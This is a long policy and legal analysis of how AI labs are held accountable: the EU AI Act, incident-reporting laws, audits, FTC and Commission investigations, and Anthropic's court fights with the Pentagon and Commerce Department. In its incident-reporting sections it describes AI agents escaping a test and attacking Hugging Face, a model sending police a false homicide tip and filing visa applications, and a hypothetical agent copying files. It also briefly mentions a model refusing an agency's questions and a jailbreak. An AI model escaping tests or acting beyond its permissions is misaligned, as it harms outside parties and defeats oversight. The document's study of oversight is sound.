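The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models cover public developers too, because its definition of a provider includes public authorities. But the Act excludes AI systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds them. A lab's model could therefore be exempt if only an intelligence service used it, but would have to meet the civilian rules if the lab also supplied it to hospitals.

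The Act lets each member state decide how far its national authorities may fine its own public bodies. A government could exempt a public hospital that misused a high-risk AI system, for example. The Act gives member states no such choice over the European Commission's separate power to fine providers of general-purpose models. A lab with no sales would face a fine of at most €15 million, but the money would go to the EU's budget, so the government that owned the lab would lose it.

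| Law | Would it bind a wholly owned lab? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois AI laws | US federal lab: almost certainly not | Congress has not consented, and public funding may not count as revenue |
| US antitrust law | Federal agency: no. Separate federal corporation: possibly | The answer depends on the statute that creates the lab |
| EU competition law | Member state's lab: yes, if it sells to customers | Purely governmental work |
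| EU AI Act | Member state's lab: yes, if it puts a model on the EU market | Systems solely for military or national security use |

### State-owned firms before Chinese regulators

China's competition law applies to state-owned companies, but it also requires the state to protect their lawful activities in industries vital to the economy. In 2011 the National Development and Reform Commission, then one of the country's antitrust authorities, announced that it was investigating two state-owned operators, China Telecom and China Unicom, over the prices they charged competitors for internet access. A newspaper under the telecommunications ministry disputed the allegations. The companies promised faster and cheaper broadband, and the commission never announced a fine.

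In *Bureaucratic Politics and China's Anti-Monopoly Law* (2014), the legal scholar Angela Zhang argues that the interests and relative power of government departments explain much of Chinese antitrust enforcement. The telecommunications case fits both her account and Wilson and Rachal's. The antitrust authority and the telecommunications ministry had the same rank, so neither could give the other orders, and the companies' chiefs ranked just below a minister.

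Later cases show that state ownership does not always protect a company from fines. In 2022 China's competition authority fined the academic database CNKI 87.6 million yuan for abusing its dominance. A state-owned nuclear company controls CNKI's parent. The fine was 5 per cent of CNKI's annual sales in China, compared with 4 per cent for Alibaba, a private company, the year before. The Cyberspace Administration, which also regulates chatbots, fined CNKI another 50 million yuan in 2023 for collecting personal data illegally. But CNKI was small and unpopular with universities, and fining it carried far less political risk than fining a national telephone company.

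China's 2023 rules on generative AI make no exception for state-owned developers. The first models that regulators approved for public use, in August 2023, included one from the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. But the rules do not cover models that an organisation develops and does not offer to the public, so a state lab could keep its most capable model outside them. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang argues that the rules give the public little protection and mainly signal the government's support for the industry. That leniency extends to private labs too, so state ownership alone cannot explain it. There is very little public evidence on how the regulators discipline state-owned AI developers.

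### Separating the owner from the regulator

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, revised its guidelines on state-owned companies in 2024. It advises governments to separate the officials who exercise ownership from those who regulate the market. Ideally, a single ownership body sets each company's broad objectives, and an independent board runs the company without ministers intervening in daily decisions. The OECD also recommends that state-owned companies obey the same general laws as private ones, that competitors be able to seek redress against them, and that outside auditors examine their accounts every year.

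For an AI lab, this would mean that a finance ministry or holding company held the shares while a different body enforced safety rules. Edwards and Waverman's study of European telephone companies suggests that such a separation can reduce favouritism even where the state keeps its shares. The guidelines are not binding, though, and they concern companies that do mainly economic work, so a government could avoid them by training its models inside a defence ministry.

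In the United States, separating ownership from regulation would also leave both under the president, who could dismiss the Treasury secretary holding a lab's shares and the head of the lab's safety regulator. A European government could separate them further by giving the safety regulator the independence that EU law already requires for telecommunications and data protection regulators.

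## Duties to disclose, explain and be audited

Separating a lab's owner from its regulator does little good if neither has to tell outsiders what it knows. Administrative accountability consists of duties to keep records, give reasons, disclose information and submit to inspection. Most of the older duties of this kind bind governments, while the new frontier AI laws mainly bind private companies. A lab that moved from private to public ownership would exchange the newer duties for the older ones, and a private lab doing secret work for the state can escape much of both.

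### Duties that come with public power

American agencies must keep records of their decisions and explain the rules they make. The EU's treaties likewise require its institutions to give reasons for their legal acts. A private lab can generally release a model, or refuse a customer access to it, without explaining why.

Anyone may request records from a US federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, and may sue if it refuses. The Act counts government-controlled corporations as agencies, so a lab that the federal government owned outright would probably have to comply with requests. But temporary government control may not give the public access to a company's records. After the government took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the campaign group Judicial Watch asked the agency running them for the companies' records of political donations. A federal appeals court rejected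 the request in 2011 because no agency official had read or used the records.

The US Freedom of Information Act exempts classified information and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made the commercial exemption easier to use by holding that a company need not show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. A lab's unpublished safety tests would usually qualify for this exemption, even after the lab had sent them to a regulator.

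Inspectors general audit agencies from within and can demand documents from the agencies' contractors. They report to both Congress and the agency head, but they can be removed or have their investigations blocked. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The defense secretary can also stop an inspector general's investigation to protect intelligence or military plans, but must explain the decision to Congress.

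The Government Accountability Office can examine many contractors' records to trace public money, and congressional committees can summon private companies as well as officials. If someone refuses, the office or the committee may have to wait for the courts. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019 and did not hear his testimony until June 2021.

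| Duty | State body | Private developer | Effect of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons and records | Yes | Only the records that particular laws require | Classified reasons can stay secret |
| Freedom of information | Yes | No, but requests can reach papers it gave an agency | Exempts classified material and trade secrets |
| Inspector general | Yes | Government contracts only | A minister can block some defence inquiries |
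| National audit office | Yes | Public money only | Limits access to intelligence work |
| Legislative inquiry | Yes | Yes | Moves classified evidence into closed hearings |
| Incident reports | EU: yes. US federal lab: not under state laws | Yes | Keeps most reports from the public |
| Outside safety audit | Seldom | Illinois, from 2028 | Keeps auditors without clearance out of classified work |
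| Whistleblower protection | Yes, with separate rules for intelligence staff | Yes, but often for some staff only | Limits who may hear classified facts |

### What the frontier laws require

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Summary of training data | Safety framework; a report with each new model | As in California | As in California |
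| Report | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Critical incidents within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if life is at risk |
| Outside audit | No annual audit, but the Commission may evaluate a model | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million a violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

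SB 53 has one provision aimed at models that a lab uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large lab must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries give officials some view of a capability lead that would not show up in sales figures. The public sees much less. A lab may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes the redaction and keeps the full text for five years. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, although the state may pass them to its legislature or the federal government.

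The weakest part of these laws is their definition of an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. More than 700 agents took part, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). According to a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said the attack fell below their state's reporting threshold. Under California's SB 53, an escaped model is reportable only if it kills or injures someone, causes harm of the kind the law defines as a "catastrophic risk", or deceives its developer in a way that materially raises that risk.

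European law is not much clearer. OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the attack, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* gives reasons to doubt that the Act's text required it to. The most relevant kind of serious incident in the Act is "serious harm to property", and property there seems to mean physical objects. The Commission has tried to address this with guidelines that cover cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice, under which developers should submit a first report on a serious breach within five days.

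Incidents can be defined more broadly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. In the federal FRONTIER bill, three of the four kinds of critical incident require no harm, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. But passing such a bill would not resolve the question of what to report. Four years after Congress ordered critical industries to report cyber incidents, officials still had no settled definition of a reportable one, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

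The American deadlines also start only when a lab discovers an incident. In July 2026, an Anthropic model being tested sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Even a 24-hour rule would have shortened the delay by only a few days. A duty to keep complete logs and check them would have shortened it more. GovAI recommends that laws specify which data labs must preserve.

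Employees may notice problems that the logs do not record. SB 53 forbids a lab to punish employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Other employees must rely on general employment law. Illinois adds stronger duties on internal reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists the RAISE Act as an exception among frontier laws because it has no whistleblower protection.

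### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The incidents of 2026 have given several authorities a reason to use older powers. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies for possible harm to consumers. In mid-October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly also wants marketing materials and testimony from their top executives, and plans to send demands to third parties. If a company refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal judge to enforce the demand.

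These demands can reach much more than the state laws can, including internal messages about what staff knew and when. But the FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive practices and has no general power over AI safety. It could most easily charge a lab that had promised safeguards it did not have, and would find it harder to charge one that had promised little. It usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. The president can dismiss its commissioners at will. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes the task force as aimed more at American industry leadership than at regulation.

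The inquiry also covers METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). The agency has declined to discuss its investigation, so it is unclear whether it suspects METR of anything or only wants its evidence. METR depends on voluntary access from labs, which may share less if they expect the government to collect whatever METR learns.

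The European Commission sent its first requests for information in August 2026, within weeks of gaining its enforcement powers. One set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In another set, the Commission asked the most advanced developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. It can also fine a company for a misleading reply.

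In October the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient. On 6 November the office sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO and other reporters that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. She said a formal investigation could follow.

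Any penalty would probably lead to a dispute over whether the AI Act covers a model that is still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Act covers such a model only if it escapes and affects the EU market. This reading is sensible, since a test that reaches outside companies is no longer only a test. But the Act mostly refers to models that a provider has placed on the market, and some lawyers reject the Commission's view.

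OpenAI is also bound by commitments it made in October 2025 to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. OpenAI began as a charity, and both states supervise how charities use their assets. It wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which has shareholders but also a stated public purpose. The states agreed not to oppose this on the condition that the non-profit foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the foundation can halt a model's release, and its chair may attend the corporation's board meetings but not sit on the board. OpenAI must also notify Delaware before making major changes to its governance.

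A company seldom gives the state this much influence over its internal structure. The undertakings give the attorneys general a legal claim if OpenAI weakens the committee, but they leave decisions about each model to people inside the company. The undertakings also depend on OpenAI's charitable origin, so states could not ask the same of Google. The latest state action against OpenAI instead relies on consumer protection law. Eight state attorneys general sued the company in mid-October 2026 for alleged violations, according to Engadget.

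### Who the auditor works for

Signatories of the White House accord promised four layers of control: a lab monitors its own models, an internal team checks that monitoring, an outside auditor assesses both, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither creates a government-appointed auditor nor sets a testing method. The auditor assesses whether controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An auditor could therefore approve a weak safeguard because it worked as the lab had planned.

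Anthropic had made a different promise earlier that month. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a lab. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see a failed test on the day it happened, while an annual auditor sees mainly the records the lab has kept. But an evaluator who spends months among a lab's staff may come to share their outlook, and the lab can withdraw the invitation because no law required it.

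| Arrangement | Chooses and pays | Can dismiss | Receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | The lab | The lab | The lab, with rules on publication |
| Accord auditor | The lab, since the accord names nobody else | The lab | A committee of the lab's board |
| Embedded evaluator | The lab decides whom to admit | The lab | Depends on the agreement with the lab |
| Commission evaluation | The European Commission | The European Commission | The European Commission |

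There is good evidence that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of the plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it cannot show how much each change contributed to the improvement.

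Hiring a respected auditor does not ensure a reliable audit. A 2012 settlement with the FTC required Facebook to hire an outside assessor of its privacy controls, and Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC. Facebook learned in December 2015 that an app developer had passed data on millions of users to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. PwC's report on the two years to February 2017 still found the controls effective.

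Illinois could follow Gujarat's example by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a levy on labs. The FRONTIER bill has a milder safeguard, a yearly report from the Government Accountability Office on whether auditors remain independent of the companies they examine. Public assignment would matter even more if only one lab remained at the frontier, because an auditor that lost that lab's business would have no other large client.

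### An incident under a classified contract

Suppose a private lab is testing an agent for a classified Pentagon project. The agent gets out of the test environment and copies files from a company that supplies American hospitals, but nobody is hurt.

The lab's security staff might learn of it within hours or, as with the Philadelphia tip, after more than two months. They could then stop the agent at once. The Pentagon would probably hear next. Defence contracts usually require contractors to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it if it affects the systems or information the contract covers, but an attack on an outside company may not count. The Pentagon could suspend the work or cancel the contract, but as the customer, it also wants the model.

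In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department. The White House task force then declared that labs must report such incidents as a matter of national security. It named no penalty for failing to report, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, is designing the reporting process, so reports would go through the department that buys the models.

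California would probably not learn of the incident, because nobody died or was injured. The same would be true of New York and Illinois once their laws take effect. The European Commission could ask questions if the agent had also reached European companies. From 2028, an Illinois auditor might find a trace of the incident in the lab's records, but could not read the classified part without clearance and the Pentagon's consent.

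The Pentagon's inspector general, the Government Accountability Office and committees of Congress can examine classified work. They might hear of the incident months later, from an employee or a routine review. They could demand documents and publish an unclassified account, but none could stop the lab from running the agent. An employee who gave the classified details to California's attorney general or a newspaper could face prosecution, whatever SB 53 provides. The hospital supplier might discover the theft on its own and sue, if it could work out who was responsible.

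The people who would learn of a problem first could stop the agent, but they have reasons to keep the matter quiet. The more independent bodies would learn late and could only publish or complain. Congress could narrow this gap with a simple rule requiring the lab to send all such reports to the inspector general and the relevant committees when it sends them to the Pentagon. This would matter more if the government owned the lab, because the lab and its customer would then answer to the same president.

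### Whether compulsion discourages candour

A frank incident report records what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards were missing. Hoefer warns that such a record is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer trying to prevent a recurrence. Labs disclosed several of the 2026 incidents themselves and soon received subpoenas, so a lawyer might reasonably advise the next lab to investigate less or write less down.

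The Trump administration now shares this worry. In October its task force threatened unspecified consequences for labs that failed to report. By November it was urging agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg. A Reuters account of the same discussions, in The Standard's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, describes the protection as covering providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies.

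But voluntary reporting was not working well before the subpoenas. Reuters notes that AI companies often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. A firm deadline with a penalty for missing it also changes the lawyer's advice, because staying silent is then risky too.

Regulators can also reward honesty without excusing the conduct. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which give a company some legal protection if it reports early and candidly. Aviation has used a similar approach since 1976, with American pilots sending confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could reduce the fine for a promptly reported escape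 and still let the victims sue. The task force's idea seems too generous if it would protect companies whatever they had done.

The anonymity of the aviation system would be hard to copy. NASA removes names before it shares a report, and there are so many pilots that readers can seldom guess who wrote it. With five frontier labs, the technical details would often identify the author, and with only one lab, the author would always be known. A dominant developer would therefore have to trust officials not to misuse its reports, and the officials would have no rival's reports to compare with them.

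## What courts can review and undo

A lab that thinks an official has misused their powers can seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether the official acted lawfully and can annul the action. Judges do not use it to decide whether a policy is wise. They seldom apply it to a private company's own conduct, so it mainly protects people and firms from the state. Anthropic used it twice against the Pentagon in 2026, winning in California and losing in Washington, largely because of the wording of two statutes.

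### The steps of a claim

A claimant first needs a decision that a court can review. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 allows challenges to "final agency action", which means the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences. A draft rule does not normally qualify. The president is not an agency under the Act, so claimants usually sue the departments that carry out his orders.

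The claimant must also have standing, which requires a concrete injury that the decision caused and that the court could remedy. A company that loses government contracts has standing, but it is not enough for a citizen to believe that the government is breaking the law.

The challenger must then show that the decision was unlawful. The official may have lacked the power to act, skipped a required procedure, violated a constitutional right or decided irrationally, which is known in American law as being "arbitrary and capricious". In *State Farm* (1983), for example, the Supreme Court rejected the government's decision to drop a rule on automatic seat belts and airbags. Officials had concluded that the seat belts would not work, but had not considered requiring airbags alone.

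The standard of review determines how closely judges examine an agency's decision. Judges generally accept the agency's findings of fact if the evidence could reasonably support those findings, even if they would have reached a different conclusion.

If the claimant wins, the court can vacate (cancel) the decision or issue an injunction ordering officials to do something or stop doing it. It can also send the decision back to the agency, which may then reach the same result with better reasons.

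### Deference after *Loper Bright*

For 40 years, American courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though an agency's view may persuade them. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to require "appropriate" safeguards. The ruling helps labs resist a regulator that stretches an old law to cover AI.

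Courts may still defer to the government in national-security cases. If a statute leaves a judgment to a particular official, the court may ask only whether that judgment was reasonable. Judges may also resolve doubts about the statute's meaning in the government's favour. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, did both in Anthropic's case, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Deferring on the statute's meaning is hard to reconcile with *Loper Bright*, which requires judges to find the best reading of a statute even when it is ambiguous.

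### The Pentagon's two designations

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) traces the dispute to autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to make its Claude models available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

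Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then wrote on X that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets him exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets agencies exclude suppliers from their contracts more generally. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey 2026) explains that a company that receives notice under the 2018 Act can petition the D.C. Circuit directly within 60 days. A challenge to the section 3252 designation had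 to start in an ordinary trial court, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in Washington and California.

Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures before her within 17 days, but the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed the financial risk to "a single private company" against the risk of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

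In California the parties disagreed about whether Hegseth's post on X was a reviewable decision. The government conceded that he had no power to order such a boycott, and argued that he could not have meant it literally. Lin ruled that the post was final, because it took effect immediately and the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly refusing contracts to companies that disobeyed. She reasoned that review for lack of authority would be pointless if an order escaped review because the official lacked authority to issue it. But she rejected one of Anthropic's claims against five agencies, including NASA, because the record did not show that they had finished deciding whether to stop using Claude.

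### Why the two courts disagreed

| Issue | Section 3252, California, 27 August | Section 4713, D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotaging or otherwise subverting a national security system | Sabotaging or otherwise manipulating a product or its data |
| Hostile intent | Required | Not required |
| Evidence of risk | No basis to expect sabotage | Enough to make the concern reasonable |
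| Reason for the designation | Punishment for speech | Refusal of a contract term |
| Skipped procedures | Unlawful | Harmless |
| Result | Designation cancelled, with a permanent injunction | Designation upheld by two votes to one |

Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert attacks, so it did not fit a company that openly stated its terms. The D.C. Circuit applied a broader statute. The Vanguard USA, quoting Anthropic's later petition, reports that the majority took "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks could therefore be a supply chain risk even if its motives were good.

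Anthropic replied that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, so it should cover only similar conduct. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson agreed in dissent that the 2018 Act requires malicious intent. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*).

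The majority's reading has some support in the text, since Congress wrote "any person" where the older law used "adversary". But the reading is very broad, because every software company controls how its product works. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud provider would become a security risk by threatening to cut off a government that did not pay its bills.

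The courts also viewed the evidence differently. The Pentagon gave its reasons for the section 3252 designation in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, its head of technology, dated three days after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version before installing it. The government did not dispute this but argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

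Lin found no basis for the fear that Anthropic would commit sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel the company to supply Claude, which would make little sense if he suspected it of sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

The D.C. Circuit accepted the later version of the government's argument. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, it was enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could supply updates. Steptoe adds that the majority relied on two episodes, one in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency and one in which Anthropic objected to a possible military operation. Lin had discussed what appear to be the same episodes and given them little weight. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.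 An Anthropic executive had "questioned" an operation, but Amodei had since told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, defends the Pentagon's position. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin's order left it free to do. The government said ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Claude out of other contractors' work. Lin answered that Michael's memorandum had never mentioned this problem and that existing rules on subcontractors seemed to address it.

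### Retaliation and harmless error

Both courts accepted that Anthropic's public statements were protected speech and that the Pentagon had acted against the company. They disagreed about whether the speech had caused the action. Under the test Lin applied, a claimant must show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action. The government must then prove that it would have done the same anyway.

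Michael's memorandum gave Anthropic strong evidence by stating that the risk had grown partly because the company was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had also accepted Anthropic's usage restrictions for two years without raising a security concern. Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of a critic.

The D.C. Circuit's majority found that Anthropic had not shown any causal link between its public criticism and its exclusion. In the majority's view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the Pentagon considered essential, and would have been entitled to do so whatever Anthropic said in public. The refusal and the criticism came in the same week, so both could have contributed, and the outcome depends heavily on who must prove what. The two courts also reviewed different measures. Lin reviewed the government-wide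 ban and the boycott, which are much harder to explain as a contract dispute than an exclusion from Pentagon contracts.

The courts also disagreed about procedural mistakes. The 2018 Act generally requires the government to warn a supplier and hear its response before excluding it, and the Pentagon had not done so. The majority called this error harmless, meaning that it did not affect the result, because Anthropic eventually responded and its answers did not change Hegseth's mind. The majority also excused the Pentagon from the constitutional requirement of a prior hearing, citing the urgency created by the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute.

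In the California case, the Pentagon skipped other steps. Its own regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract. The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters mentioned none. Lin held that such errors are harmless only if they clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the result. She declined to assume that Hegseth would have ignored better information.

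Lin's approach seems better suited to disputes over AI. The Pentagon began with a mistaken belief about how Claude worked, and a short exchange of letters could have corrected it before Hegseth committed himself publicly. The majority's approach also favours an official who has made up his mind in advance, since he can say a hearing would not have changed it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges, or the full D.C. Circuit, to reconsider. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. The court had not ruled on the petition by mid-November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing. Courts seldom grant such petitions, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflict with California improve Anthropic's chances.

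Both rulings remain in force because they concern different statutes. Lin's injunction blocks the government-wide ban, but the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own contracts under section 4713. According to Mondaq, a contractor may generally keep using Claude in work unrelated to those contracts. Anthropic therefore avoided the broadest penalties, but the government kept the power it most needed to remove an unwanted supplier.

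### The June export order

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone that day. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while testing them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

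The government cited national security but did not publish the order or its reasons. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The company said the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws that were already public, but outsiders could not judge whether this was true.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The Act lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent chipmakers such letters about particular Chinese customers, but an order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

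The 2018 export law exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review, so a company cannot make the usual argument that an order is arbitrary or poorly explained. It can still claim that the order violates the Constitution. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld a similar exclusion in an earlier export law, partly because courts could still hear constitutional claims and claims that officials had exceeded their powers.

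A claim of the second kind must meet a very strict test. The Supreme Court said in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) that an agency must have acted entirely outside its powers and against a specific prohibition in a statute. A challenger could argue that fixing faults in ordinary software has little to do with weapons of mass destruction, and that a foreigner who uses a model on an American server has not exported it. These are reasonable arguments about what the export law means, but they might not meet this test.

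Anthropic did not sue over the June order and thanked the administration for working with it on a solution. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, sued in Washington on 23 June. Legion makes software for lawyers and relies on Anthropic's models. It employs Canadian developers in Canada, who could no longer do their jobs. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction.

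Legion probably had standing even though the order was not addressed to it. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge emissions rules for cars because the rules predictably reduced their sales. The exclusion in the export law and the timing of the suit were greater obstacles. The models were still offline when Legion sued, but the restriction on Fable 5 proved temporary. Once officials withdraw an order, courts usually dismiss a request to block it as moot, unless the officials seem likely to issue it again. Legion's suit does not appear to have produced a ruling on whether the order was lawful.

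The government can therefore take a frontier model off the market for a short time with little risk that a judge will examine its reasons. Congress could change this by letting judges review such orders in private within a few days, as they already do with some surveillance requests. Officials would then have to explain a dangerous jailbreak to an independent judge, but would not have to disclose it to the public.

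### When a regulator does too little

So far the claimants have wanted courts to stop the government from acting. A person harmed by an unsafe model may want the opposite, a court order that makes a regulator enforce the law. American courts rarely grant such orders.

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. The Court reasoned that an agency cannot pursue every violation, knows better than a judge how to use its staff, and doesn't use its coercive power against anyone when it declines to act.

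The presumption has limits. A court can review a refusal if the statute says when the agency must act, or if the agency wrongly believes that it has no power. The Court left open whether courts can review a policy so extreme that the agency abandons its duties. Courts can also review a refusal to make new rules. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency had given inadequate reasons for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from cars.

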